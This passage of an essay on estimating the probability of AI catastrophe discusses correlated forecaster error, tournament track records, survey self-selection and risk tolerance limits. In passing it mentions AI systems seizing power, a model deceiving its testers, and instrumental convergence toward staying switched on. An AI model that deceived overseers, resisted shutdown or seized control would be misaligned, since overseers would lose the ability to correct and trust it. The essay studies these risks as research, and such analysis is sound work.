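| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The spread of estimates overstates the likely error of a large panel's average when r is below 0.5 and understates it when r is above 0.5. A single expert's likely error is at least as large as the spread, whatever the value of r.

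We can't infer r from the estimates alone, because s cancels out whenever we compare them. To measure r, we need many questions with known answers, and we then have to judge whether AI catastrophe resembles those questions.

### Errors that language models share

Language models are convenient for measuring shared error because they can answer the same question hundreds of times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) compared 15 models' rough numerical estimates for 529 problems with the true values. For a typical model, the error common to all its answers to a problem made up about 91% of the variance. Thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if there had been no shared error.

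Thirty copies of one model are a poor stand-in for thirty people, so the comparison between different models is more relevant. Their errors still had a correlation of 0.59, which makes thirty answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family weren't detectably more alike in their errors than models from different families. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the shared error, but removing the suspicious problems changed little.

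Debate made the shared error harder to notice. After the models read one another's answers and revised their own, the spread within a team shrank by 93%, while the shared error hardly changed. A decision-maker who measured uncertainty by disagreement would have become far more confident for no good reason. People in the 2022 tournament and the adversarial collaboration barely converged, so their discussions at least didn't create this false reassurance.

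Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

The 0.77 is probably too high for the model above. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from each probability, so a surprising outcome counts as an error for every forecaster. Two people who independently guess 45% or 55% at random for a series of fair coin tosses would have errors that correlate at 0.99. If researchers measured the human correlations differently, the comparison with people isn't fair either.

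Kauk's 241 language models gave similar estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, mostly between 3.5% and 15.8%. If their errors have a correlation r of 0.59, dividing the spread by √(1 − r) widens that range to about 2% to 20%. With a correlation of 0.9, the range becomes 0.3% to 37%. Nobody has measured the correlation for questions about extinction, so neither range is reliable. But the correction clearly matters more for estimates that are close together than for those from the 2022 tournament, which were already very far apart.

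### What happened when forecasts came due

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* presented the first scores from the 2022 tournament. By then, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%.

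Forecasts of when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad show that two groups can disagree and still err in the same direction. The experts' median date was five years too late, and the superforecasters' was ten years too late.

Two questions about climate technology followed the same pattern. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

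In all three cases, the outcome fell outside the range between the two groups' medians. The experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters each time, so their forecasts were closer to the outcome than the superforecasters' on AI but further from it on climate.

These examples probably exaggerate how often the groups went wrong together, because the institute chose them as surprises. Some individuals were presumably closer than their group's median. Over the 38 questions, the participants' median forecasts were also more accurate than individual forecasters' by about one standard deviation. That suggests much of the error differed from person to person, since taking a median can't remove an error that everyone shares.

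Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most, but predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

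Todd's scorecard is informal, and many of the misses occurred because AI progress sped up in 2024. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. If other forecasters made the same error, a dozen of their misses may give little more evidence about their judgment than one would, just as 100 experts with correlated estimates may be only as informative as two independent ones.

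Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. In Epoch AI's survey, the median respondent predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks.

*Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) shows that the uncertainty of an economic forecast equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future shocks that affect everyone. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to uncertainty over short periods in stable conditions, but becomes a poor one as the period lengthens and conditions grow less stable. Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 cover a very long period, and conditions in the field are hardly stable.

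### From the speed of AI to catastrophe

None of this shows that estimates of catastrophe are too low, but faster progress gives dangerous AI more time to appear before a deadline and people less time to prepare. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, when they assumed that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. Accepting a faster timetable would therefore raise both groups' estimates, but the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters'.

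The two sides in the adversarial collaboration already agreed that powerful AI was coming and disagreed about what would happen next. A mathematics score is weak evidence of whether people can control such an AI.

Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. A skeptic can argue from this that obstacles outside the models slow AI's effects on the world, and might slow a catastrophe too. Someone more worried can answer that an AI wouldn't need to raise GDP before seizing power.

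Past accuracy doesn't settle the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, so more accurate people weren't consistently more or less worried about extinction.

The record supports the narrower conclusion that well-informed people who disagree about AI can still be wrong about it in the same direction, so an analyst shouldn't assume that r is zero for AI catastrophe.

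### Assumptions that forecasters may share

Most people who estimate the risk start from the same few scenarios, such as a pandemic designed with AI's help or an AI that seizes power. If there are other routes to catastrophe, all of these estimates are too low, just as the engineering assessments were when they left out scenarios. People who added something for unknown dangers may have avoided this error.

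Many high estimates assume that governments will not respond strongly. If governments do respond strongly, those estimates will be too high as forecasts. Skeptics often assume the opposite, that people will deal with dangers as they appear, and their estimates will be too low if that is wrong. Because the two groups assume different things, the spread between their estimates reflects some of the uncertainty about how people will respond.

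Historical analogies may lower everyone's estimate of extinction risk. Humanity has survived every technology so far, but nobody would be here to make the comparison if it hadn't. The early collider analysis also failed to account for this selection effect.

Analysts can also agree because they use the same method. For example, titotal extends a trend from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. Ten analysts who extended the same line would all get the same probability. But the death tolls in the data span only three orders of magnitude, and the line has to be extended by another seven. If the trend curves down even slightly over that range, the result could be a thousand times too high.

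When people read the same material, their estimates move toward the numbers in it. titotal imagines a prominent researcher who puts the probability of a new danger at 5%. Other people repeat the number or adjust from it, until 5% seems the moderate view. If the researcher had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate view instead. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates and survey results on AI risk, and four of them were exactly 5%.

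AI forecasters could become another source that everyone reads. Spiro compared Metaculus forecasts made before and after the release of ChatGPT and found no statistically significant evidence of their influence. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

Rounding probably pushes very low estimates up. People asked to answer in percentages often choose familiar ones such as 1%, 5% or 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 50,000 and writes 1% has multiplied it by 500. In the tournament organizers' experiment, members of the public gave far lower answers when they wrote odds and saw examples of unlikely events. Rounding can also lower an estimate, as when someone with a small but real worry writes 0%.

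Some of these shared assumptions raise the estimates and others lower them, and nobody knows by how much, so they don't justify moving every estimate up or down. But they make the median less reliable than it would be if the same number of people had estimated independently.

### The case that the spread is too wide

The opposing view is that much of the spread is noise, and that people collectively know more than their scattered answers suggest. Vague questions cause some of the noise, because one expert may be estimating the probability of extinction and another the probability of loss of control.

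People also find it very hard to produce such numbers. titotal compares the task with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who has no idea can still rule out 20 billion people, or fewer than 10,000, which limits how wrong the guess can be. A small probability has no such lower bound, so a guess can be wrong by almost any factor. Multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps spreads the results further. titotal concludes that the estimates aren't informative, and thinks their range could easily have been wider.

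A defender of pooling can accept much of this and still trust the average, because averaging cancels personal noise. With r = 0.1, the average of 100 estimates is typically wrong by only about a third of the visible spread. The human correlations that Spiro cites suggest that r is roughly this size, and the success of the median in the 2022 tournament is further evidence. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) adds that when events are still very uncertain, forecasters as a group are unlikely to hold much useful information, and methods that treat their differences as noise do relatively well.

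The argument from noise is convincing for the most extreme estimates. Estimates of one in 100 billion and 99.99% probably have more to do with how people choose numbers than with AI. The argument is much weaker for the gap that remained after the adversarial collaboration, where both sides answered the same carefully defined question.

Averaging estimates can cancel out their random errors without making the average accurate. If everyone relies on the same wrong assumption, a thousand more estimates will make the average more stable, but it will still be wrong.

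### Telling noise from shared error

Forecasters can't wait for a catastrophe to measure their errors. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that there are no good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes. Researchers can still run experiments on the forecasters.

Researchers could ask the same people the same question again after several months. If a person's odds change tenfold without any important news, most of the answer was noise. Researchers could also randomly assign people to read earlier estimates of around 5%, estimates of around 0.1%, or no estimates. If the medians of the groups that saw estimates moved toward those numbers, shared reading would be a serious problem.

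A more ambitious test would recruit groups with separate training, such as AI safety researchers, epidemiologists, insurers and people who assess reactors. Each group would write its own list of scenarios, and its members would give estimates before seeing anyone else's. If the spread were mostly noise, individuals would differ widely but the groups' averages would be similar.

Suppose each group has 50 members whose odds typically differ from their group's average (taken on the log-odds scale) by a factor of 30. Chance alone would rarely put two groups' averages more than a factor of four apart. A gap of a factor of 20 would be strong evidence that members of at least one group shared an error, but it wouldn't show which group. Researchers would also have to check whether people had joined a group because of their views on AI.

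Close agreement between the groups would be reassuring only if they had learned separately. Language models from different families made many of the same errors, and researchers at rival AI companies may too if they read the same papers. Even people from different professions would share one limitation, since none of them has observed an AI far more capable than humans.

Forecasting tournaments on shorter-term questions would help measure r. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends questions about AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Analysts could then check how often all three were wrong in the same direction. How to extend the results to questions decades away remains an open problem.

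The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so if it happens, both groups will again have underestimated AI progress.

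## Whether self-selection pushes the estimates up or down

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. Half of them put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and half put it at 20%, so the true average is 10.5%. Everyone receives a survey, but only 5% of the calmer half reply (25 people), compared with 30% of the more worried half (150 people). The average of the replies is

(25 × 1% + 150 × 20%) / 175 = 17.3%.

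The survey overstates the average by almost seven percentage points, even though everyone who replied was honest. If the response rates were reversed, its average would be 3.7%.

In general, if x is a person's estimate, r is that person's chance of replying and r̄ is the average chance, the expected error is approximately

survey average − true average = Cov(r, x) / r̄.

The covariance, Cov(r, x), measures how much people's estimates and their chances of replying rise and fall together. A low response rate doesn't bias the average by itself. If 5% of both halves replied, the average would still be about 10.5%. But a low rate magnifies the effect of any link between opinion and replying, because the covariance is divided by the response rate. The covariance can't be calculated from the replies alone, since it also depends on the people who didn't reply.

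### Who enters the field and who answers

People who think AI might kill everyone have an obvious reason to work on preventing it, so AI safety researchers are probably more worried than average when they enter the field. Many of them also want their views counted. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, writes in its methodology *FAQ* that a handful of people contacted it to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. Journalists are also more likely to report on a researcher who says 70% than on one who says 0.5%.

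Skeptics sometimes refuse to take part, which also raises the average. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who had declined its survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them were worried about the possible consequences of this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that a conference speaker reacted similarly to an earlier survey, refusing to answer "such a biased questionnaire."

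Career choices can also push the estimates down. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or worth taking, is more likely to accept a job building advanced AI, while the most worried people may turn such jobs down or resign. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions career selection as a reason AI researchers' estimates may be too low.

Some people at AI companies are worried about catastrophe, and some joined for that reason, hoping to make the technology safer. Hubinger gave his high estimate while working at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he also said the company has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Without asking them, an outsider can't tell whether a company's staff are more or less worried than other researchers.

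### Why the direction was clearer in engineering

The people who assessed rockets and reactors often worked for, or with, the organizations that built and ran them, and those organizations wanted low risk estimates. NASA set aside the failure record of similar boosters and stopped the Apollo assessments when they looked too pessimistic. In Lochbaum's comparisons, the nuclear industry's estimates were far below its regulator's. Someone could have guessed fairly well whether an assessment was too high or too low just by knowing who paid for it.

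In those engineering cases, selection mostly meant that managers had several estimates available and used a low one. In a survey of AI researchers, selection affects whose estimates are included, and no single employer decides whose answers reach the public.

Incentives around AI also push estimates in both directions. A company benefits from low estimates if it wants to avoid regulation, but may benefit from high ones if it wants investors to believe its technology is powerful. A charity that raises money to prevent catastrophe has a reason to prefer high estimates, while an academic who fears looking like a crank has a reason to give a low one. Axios reports that observers interpreted Hubinger's statement, made weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate fear marketing, so they disagreed about whether the number would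 hurt or help the company.

Critics have raised the same suspicion about the 2023 survey, which received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which fund work on AI risk. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please funders because such money has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. This is a reasonable defense against the charge of slanting the answers, but funders can still influence which questions researchers ask.

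An engineer reviewing a manufacturer's safety case can reasonably start by assuming that the true risk is higher than stated, but a reader of AI surveys has to look at who replied before assuming that the estimates are too low or too high.

### Checks on the people who did not reply

The 2023 survey offers the best evidence because its organizers tried to hide the topic and then studied the people who didn't reply. Grace and colleagues wrote to 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 15%. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress," although the invitation linked to earlier surveys.

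Almost all respondents (95%) finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing, and they might have been skeptics who disliked what they saw. On a question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, a probability of at least 5%. If all 492 had answered this question with a probability below 5%, that share would have fallen to about 49%.

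The far larger group who never opened the survey is harder to study. The team compared the public profiles of random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

| Group | How often they took part | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median for extinction or similar was 5%, the same as for academics |
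| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average | 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5%, against 58% of everyone |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average | Those who had studied there gave a median of 10% for extinction or similar, against 5% for North America and Europe |

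Of these differences, only the last has a clear effect on the central estimate, and it makes the survey's result slightly too low.

Researchers can correct for such gaps by giving extra weight to responses from the kinds of people who seldom reply. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a study of how scientists use AI, weights responses by field, publications, citations, career length and earlier AI use. The method assumes that people who match on these traits have the same views whether or not they reply. If the calm and worried halves of the 1,000 researchers in the example were identical in age, field and citations, weighting by those traits would leave the survey average at 17.3%.

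AI Impacts responds more directly to the suspicion that alarmed people drove the result. Respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar, the same as the whole sample. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about it "a great deal," which also limits how many safety campaigners the sample could have included.

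This is strong evidence that committed activists didn't produce the median, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias. People who feel vaguely uneasy about AI may be slightly more willing to answer questions about its future, and firm skeptics slightly less.

Readers of Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued about how large the bias would have to be to matter. One noted that leading medical journals often expect response rates above 60% and thought 15% was too low to support conclusions about researchers in general. Paul Christiano replied that about 40% of respondents had given extinction or something similarly bad a probability of at least 10%. He calculated that if such people were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be only about 20%.

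The exact correction uses odds. If worried people are k times as likely to reply, then

true odds = survey odds / k.

If worried people were three times as likely to reply, a 40% share among respondents (odds of 2 to 3) would imply a true share of 18% (odds of 2 to 9). Christiano found a threefold gap implausible because the invitation didn't mention risk and the largest gaps in response rates between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. A 1.5-fold gap would put the true share at about 31%, or at 50% if worried people were less likely to reply.

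The same formula shows that the well-known median of 5% is somewhat sensitive to self-selection. The 58% of respondents who answered 5% or more correspond to odds of 1.37, so a gap of only 1.4 would bring the true median below 5%. It probably wouldn't fall far. With a gap of 1.5, it would be among the highest answers below 5%, so the typical researcher would still put the risk at perhaps a few percent.

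Other surveys of AI researchers have lower response rates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a neutral invitation sent to 10,550 randomly selected authors. It reached 9,407 of them, but only 6.2% of those took part, so the respondents were not a random sample. The London survey in which few researchers named existential risk as their main worry had a response rate of about 4%. Anyone who dismisses the 2023 survey for its low response rate should trust the London survey even less.

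Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents to their survey at random and wrote to them personally, explaining that an answer would help to measure bias. Three replied. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to support a conclusion, and the question was about dates, not catastrophe.

### Does studying the arguments make people worried?

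If AI safety researchers give high estimates because they were already worried when they entered the field, their estimates may add little evidence beyond whatever first worried them. But if studying the subject made them worried, their estimates deserve more attention, as a geologist's view of a volcano does.

In 2023, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues point out that concern may be what made them think about it. (Their paper also includes a far larger gap on the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, where 71% of the first group supposedly went above 10%. That conflicts with the median of 5% listed elsewhere in the paper for the same group and question.)

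Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines participants' knowledge more closely. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and reported how well they knew various technical terms, but they didn't give probabilities, despite the paper's title.

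One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

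Roughly ten of the participants were AI safety researchers, many of them from a fellowship that Field also attended. They scored 1.57 out of 5 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics scored 3.27. This small group knew the terms and was far more worried, so it could have produced much of the correlation by itself. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

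The survey also included an experiment that could, in principle, separate the two explanations. Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts: a warning about technology by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI misuse that did not discuss extinction. Participants then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past the reading, so the experiment could not have detected anything but a large effect.

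The Harvard event produced a clearer change. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after. Their mean estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

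| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

One would expect this pattern if hearing the case for the first time makes people more worried and hearing it again does little. But the study has serious limits. It had no control group, half the audience is missing from the results, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves, and the fall among experts came from two people.

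Before the event, the audience was already about 34 points above the 2023 researchers' mean, and the evening's arguments added another six. The question's wording and the passage of time explain some of the 34-point gap, but most of the audience had evidently been worried before they arrived.

Familiarity with the arguments also did not predict attendees' estimates beforehand. That seems to be evidence against the idea that studying them causes concern, but self-selection could have hidden the link. Suppose that people who know the arguments attend whether or not they find them convincing, while people who don't know them attend only if the subject already frightens them. The newcomers attending would then be unusually worried, and knowledge would appear to make no difference among attendees even if it did in the wider population.

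People's estimates depend on what they read as well as how much. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts showed members of the American public arguments that AI is dangerous, along with a control argument. On average, participants found all of them moderately compelling, including the control. The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising participants' probabilities. AI Impacts reports that adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the change. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, an older test of essays on AI risk, was too noisy to show which essay worked best.

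So exposure to the arguments probably changes minds, but a person who reads only one side's best material will move toward that side's level of worry, whether or not that side is right. The effect also seems to fade as people become familiar with the arguments, which is consistent with how little the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration changed their minds.

A third possibility is that the same habit of mind leads people both to study AI safety and to worry about AI. Field cites a distinction between engineers, who reason from the failures of existing systems, and more philosophical thinkers, who consider the limits of very advanced ones. People who enjoy the philosophical approach may find the safety literature both more interesting and more convincing.

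Self-selection can even reflect good evidence. A researcher who becomes alarmed after watching a model deceive its testers has a sound reason to move into safety work. Finding that safety researchers were worried before they joined the field would therefore not show that their worry was mistaken.

### Studies that would separate learning from selection

The most direct test is to assign reading at random on a much larger scale than Field did. Researchers could give several hundred machine learning students the best case for concern, the best case against it, both, or something unrelated, and ask for their probability estimates before, immediately after and a year later. If reading both cases raised estimates more than the unrelated reading did, and the increase lasted, that would be good evidence that studying the arguments causes concern.

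Researchers could also follow people from before they choose a career. Suppose they ask every new doctoral student in machine learning for an estimate and ask again eight years later, when those who went into safety work average 18% and the others average 5%. If the same two groups had averaged 15% and 4% as new students, 11 of the 13 points between them existed from the start. The study would also show whether people who join AI companies began with lower estimates and whether the most worried leave.

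Neither study would reveal what the whole field thinks. For that, researchers need answers from nearly everyone in a small random sample. If a fraction R of the sample replies and a share s of the replies are at 5% or more, the true share in the sample must lie between

sR and sR + (1 − R).

With s = 58% and R = 15%, as in the 2023 survey, the limits are 9% and 94%. If R were 80%, they would be 46% and 66%. Neither pair of limits depends on any assumption about the people who did not respond.

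Getting 80% of busy researchers to reply would be difficult. In a small randomized pilot for the 2023 survey, offering $50 substantially raised the response rate. But when a commenter suggested paying a smaller sample $100 each, Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and that it had, if anything, lowered the rate. A serious attempt might need several hundred dollars per person, plus phone calls and help from employers. Paying 400 respondents $300 each would cost $120,000, slightly less than the roughly $138,000 that the same commenter calculated for payments in 2023.

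### When the limit is close to the estimate

Until someone runs such studies, a decision-maker may have to use a survey with an unknown bias. Suppose the survey average is 12% and the tolerance limit is 10%. If the decision-maker knows that the bias is exactly five points but not its direction, the true average could be 7% or 17%, so they can't tell whether it exceeds the limit. If they know only that the bias is upward and between three and eight points, they can conclude that the true average is between 4% and 9%, which is below the limit. A downward bias of any size would put the true average above the limit.

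The size of the bias matters as well as its direction, since correcting for an upward bias of one percentage point would still leave the average at 11%. The closer the limit is to the estimate, the smaller the bias needed to change whether the estimate exceeds it, and the more the bias's direction matters. When the limit is one in a million, no plausible selection effect would bring the average of a survey like this one below it.

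A decision-maker who ignores worried experts, on the grounds that they chose their field because they were worried, can replace an upward bias with a larger downward one. In the example of the 1,000 researchers, discarding the 150 worried replies leaves 25 with an average of 1%, which is 9.5 percentage points too low, while the original survey was 6.8 points too high. Removing exactly 125 of the worried replies would produce the correct 10.5%, but nobody could choose that number without knowing how often each half had replied.

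Someone who knew the response rates could keep every reply. They would count each calm reply as 20 people and each worried reply as three and a third, so each half would again represent 500 people.

The reason for excluding safety researchers would also apply to company staff who took their jobs because they weren't worried. Excluding both groups would remove many of the people who know most about how AI systems fail, and leave mostly researchers who have thought little about the question. Publishing separate estimates for safety researchers, company staff and everyone else, with each group's response rate, is better because decision-makers could see whether the conclusion depends on which group they believe.

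## When the choice between the three answers changes the verdict

A very rough estimate is enough when it is far from the tolerance limit, so a decision-maker should check that distance before deciding whether to widen estimates, pool them or stop comparing them with a limit.

### Limits in use and limits proposed

The best-known limit comes from aviation. As Koessler and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) compiles similar limits for reactors, rockets and buildings.

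In the 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed limiting the risk of human extinction from AI to between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The physicist Arthur Compton set a precedent in 1945, when he approved the first atomic bomb test after calculating the odds of a runaway fusion reaction. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of AI in the same way.

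| Harm | Highest acceptable probability | Unit | Who set or proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | Flight-hour | FAA |
| Reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year | United States, Japan |
| Reactor core damage | 1 in 100,000 | Reactor-year | Russia, France, Finland, Canada |
| Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | Reactor-year | The same six countries |
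| Death of a member of the public from a nuclear plant | 1 in 10,000 (above 1 in 1 million, not yet "broadly acceptable") | Plant-year | United Kingdom |
| Harm to the most endangered member of the public from a rocket | 1 in 1 million | Launch | United States |
| Structural failure of a concert hall or similar building | 1 in 10 million | Year | European building standard |
| Runaway fusion reaction | Slightly under 1 in 3 million | One bomb test | Compton, who accepted this estimate |
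| Human extinction caused by AI | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | Apparently a year | Russell |

Russell doesn't give a time unit for the extinction risk, but he most likely means per year. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell likened a risk of one in 100 million to that from an asteroid. An annual risk of one in 100 million matches titotal's figure of about one in a million per century.

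Russell derives the extinction limit from a limit on meltdowns, which is one in ten million a year in the interview and one in a million in Koch's account. Both meltdown limits are stricter than the regulators' limits for core damage, but the extinction limit isn't especially strict given the number of lives at stake. Suppose 400 reactors each have a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is four deaths a year, compared with 80 for a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million.

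AI companies have mostly not proposed numbers for acceptable risk. According to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell has instead asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

### Estimates and limits in the same unit

Axios compares a one-in-ten risk from AI with the risk people would tolerate from a plane, a drug or a reactor. But a passenger thinks about one flight and a regulator about one year of operation, while Hubinger's 10% estimate covers a decade of AI development worldwide.

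If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, a probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly probability of

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

| Estimate | Years covered | Yearly probability | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 78 | 0.005% | 4,900 |
| AI experts, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 78 | 0.04% | 39,000 |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress: 10% by 2100 | 74 | 0.14% | 140,000 |
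| Summit attendees, 2026: 25% by 2100 | 74 | 0.4% | 390,000 |
| Hubinger, 2026: over 10% in ten years | 10 | Over 1% | Over 1 million |
| Turner, 2026: one in three in ten years | 10 | 4% | 4 million |

These estimates still cover different events, and the summit's includes causes other than AI. But converting them to yearly risks changes their order. Hubinger's 10% is lower than the summit's 25%, yet it implies a yearly risk more than twice as high.

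The time unit also affects Russell's claim that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous." A 10% risk would be 10 million to 100 million times too high if compared directly with the proposed limits. Spread over a century, the risk is about 0.1% a year, which gives Russell's multiples.

Assuming a constant yearly chance can badly misstate when the danger arrives. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, or about one in 8 million a year. The average yearly rate to 2100 is about 390 times as high, so applying it to the 2020s would greatly exaggerate the risk these forecasters saw in that decade. Even one in 8 million, though, is about 12 times Russell's looser limit.

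*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) distinguishes risks that recur every year from the risks of a single event, such as the creation of a particular technology. Suppose the only danger is a 5% chance of catastrophe when someone first switches on a superintelligent system. Spread over 74 years, this is about 0.07% a year, which would satisfy a yearly limit of 0.1%. But in the year of the launch, the risk would be 50 times the limit.

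Extending a short-range estimate is just as risky. A constant yearly chance that adds up to 10% over ten years adds up to 65% over a century. Someone who estimates 10% for the decade may not believe 65% for the century, because they may expect people either to solve the problem or to fail within a few decades.

### The break-even probability

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts how governments and companies should set limits. Participants generally agreed that limits should be justified and should account for uncertainty, but not on how to justify them. Borrowing from other industries is one option. Another is to compare costs and benefits, which gives a break-even probability:

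p* = cost of the precaution / harm it would avoid.

The harm avoided is the loss from the catastrophe multiplied by the share of the risk that the precaution removes. If the probability of catastrophe is above p*, the precaution is worth its cost.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so at which US agencies value a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). Suppose a safety program costs 1% of output for ten years, or $8,500 per person. If it halves the risk, it avoids a loss of $5 million per person when catastrophe would otherwise be certain, so

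p* = 8,500 / 5,000,000 = 0.17%.

If the program removes only a hundredth of the risk, p* is 8.5%. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on whether safety work succeeds, which is about as uncertain as the risk itself.

Jones's own model allows for discounting and diminishing returns. With its baseline values, the first dollar is worth spending once the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.24%. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most scenarios considered, even if we give no weight to future generations. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

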